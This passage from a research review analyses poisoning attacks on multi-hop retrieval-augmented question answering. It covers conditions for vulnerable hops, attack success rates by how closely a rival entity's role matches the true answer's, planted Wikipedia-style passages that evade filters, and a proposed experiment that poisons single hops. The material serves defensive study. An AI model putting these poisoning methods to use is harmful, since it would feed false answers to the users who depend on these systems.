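Zhou and colleagues propose two conditions for a vulnerable hop. First, the retrieved article must mention a rival entity of the right type in a role similar to the correct answer's. If the question asks for a parent company, a firm described as a controlling owner is a better rival than one described as an investor. Second, the relation must be loose enough to leave some doubt about the answer, like "primary subsidiary" but unlike the country code of a headquarters address.

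They express this as a condition for the model to choose the rival:

α × ΔR < β × ΔS

Here ΔR is how much better the true entity fits the question, and ΔS is how much more prominent the attacker has made the rival. The weights α and β are how much the model relies on each. Zhou and colleagues offer the formula for generating predictions and don't claim that models calculate anything like it.

One prediction is that attacks become less effective the less the rival's role resembles the true entity's. To check this, the 144 test questions were divided into three equal groups.

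| Rival's role compared with the true entity's | Questions | Attacks that caused a wrong search | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 48 | 95.8% | 85.9–98.9% |
| Adjacent | 48 | 85.4% | 72.8–92.8% |
| Distant | 48 | 68.8% | 54.6–80.2% |

The difference between the top and bottom groups is statistically clear, though neighbouring groups overlap. A smaller test on 50 development questions used fixed edits, whereas the main test used edits revised until they worked. The wrong-pick rate was 52% for rivals in similar roles and 24% for the others.

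This is the best evidence that some hops are weaker than others for reasons unrelated to their position. But the groups contain different questions, which may differ in other ways, and in some of them the rival may be an equally good answer. Zhou and colleagues also don't report success by hop. The attack in the AXA example targets what they label hop 2, but one case can't show whether middle hops are generally weaker.

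Their attack used only true statements, so it needed a rival that had a real connection to the subject. An attacker who can plant false passages can invent that connection, though a plausible rival still helps. *TRIS* describes a planted passage that copied the style of a genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the answer entity. It got past all three layers of the filter, partly because the substitute was believable. Passages like this accounted for most of the 14% of attacks on HotpotQA that still succeeded. *TRIS* argues that multi-hop questions make the problem worse because an attacker needs to corrupt only one hop, but it doesn't measure the hops separately.

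Clean evidence can be scarce at a hop because the retriever misses it, even when the corpus contains it. *S²LMR* (2026) tested a retriever with no attacker present and gave it the correct passages for all earlier hops. The right passage failed to outrank a distractor in 66% of cases at the first hop, 53% at the second and 80% at the third. The paper's improved retriever, which accounts for each passage's position in the sequence, ranked the right passage first at all three hops in 98–99% of samples, compared with 8.5% for the original. How weak a hop is can therefore depend on the system, even when the question is the same.

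Some systems filter passages by scoring them against the user's question before the model reads them, which can add to the problem. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) found that one such score's ability to distinguish useful passages fell from 0.819 on two-hop questions to 0.677 on four-hop ones, where 0.5 is chance. An article about Mack Rides looks only loosely related to a question about Lost Gravity until the system knows who built the ride. A filter might therefore discard the genuine article and keep a planted passage that repeats the user's question. The paper didn't test planted passages, but this effect would make later hops more vulnerable even if the corpus had plenty of clean evidence.

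### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published experiment seems to poison one hop at a time in a system that writes its own queries. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) offers a useful template, although it aimed to repair errors. It used a self-ask system and fetched extra passages at no hops, at every hop, or only at hops that seemed to lack the necessary fact, while keeping the corpus and model the same. Adding planted passages at a chosen hop instead would test the effect of poisoning that hop.

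The questions should have at least three hops, since every hop in a two-hop question is either the first or the last. The system should answer them correctly through the intended hops without an attack. The experimenters could screen out shortcuts by removing the genuine first-hop passages and dropping any question the system still gets right.

The experiment would then run each question under four conditions, with planted passages at the first, middle or last hop, or at none. The number, length and style of the passages would be the same for each hop. Luo and colleagues' advice to count planted results per search also applies, because an agent might search three times for one hop and once for another.

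Two versions of the test would separate exposure from the other factors:

- In the equal-exposure version, the experimenters insert the planted passages into the results of the first search for the chosen hop. Their exact rank may not matter much, since moving false documents from the front to the back of the results changed Zhu and colleagues' average rate by less than two points.
- In the natural version, the passages sit in the corpus and the retriever either finds them or doesn't.

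If the first hop is the best target only in the natural version, its advantage comes from predictable queries. If it is still the best target when exposure is equal, its advantage probably comes from redirecting the later searches, and we could use the logs of adoption and carry-through to confirm this.

Experiments also have to separate a hop's position from the kind of fact it retrieves. The last hop often retrieves a country or a date, while the first often retrieves a person or a company, and some of these may be easier to falsify wherever they appear. Testing the same fact in different positions separates the two effects. "Who built Lost Gravity?" is the first hop of a question about the maker's country, but it is the last hop of "Who built the roller coaster that opened at Walibi Holland in 2016?" A planted passage naming Zamperla as the maker can attack both questions. If such passages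 succeed about equally often in each position, but their success varies a lot between facts, the weakest-hop answer is right.

The experiment would need more than the 100 questions common in this field. Reliably distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 questions per condition if each condition uses different questions. Running every question under all four conditions should reduce that number.
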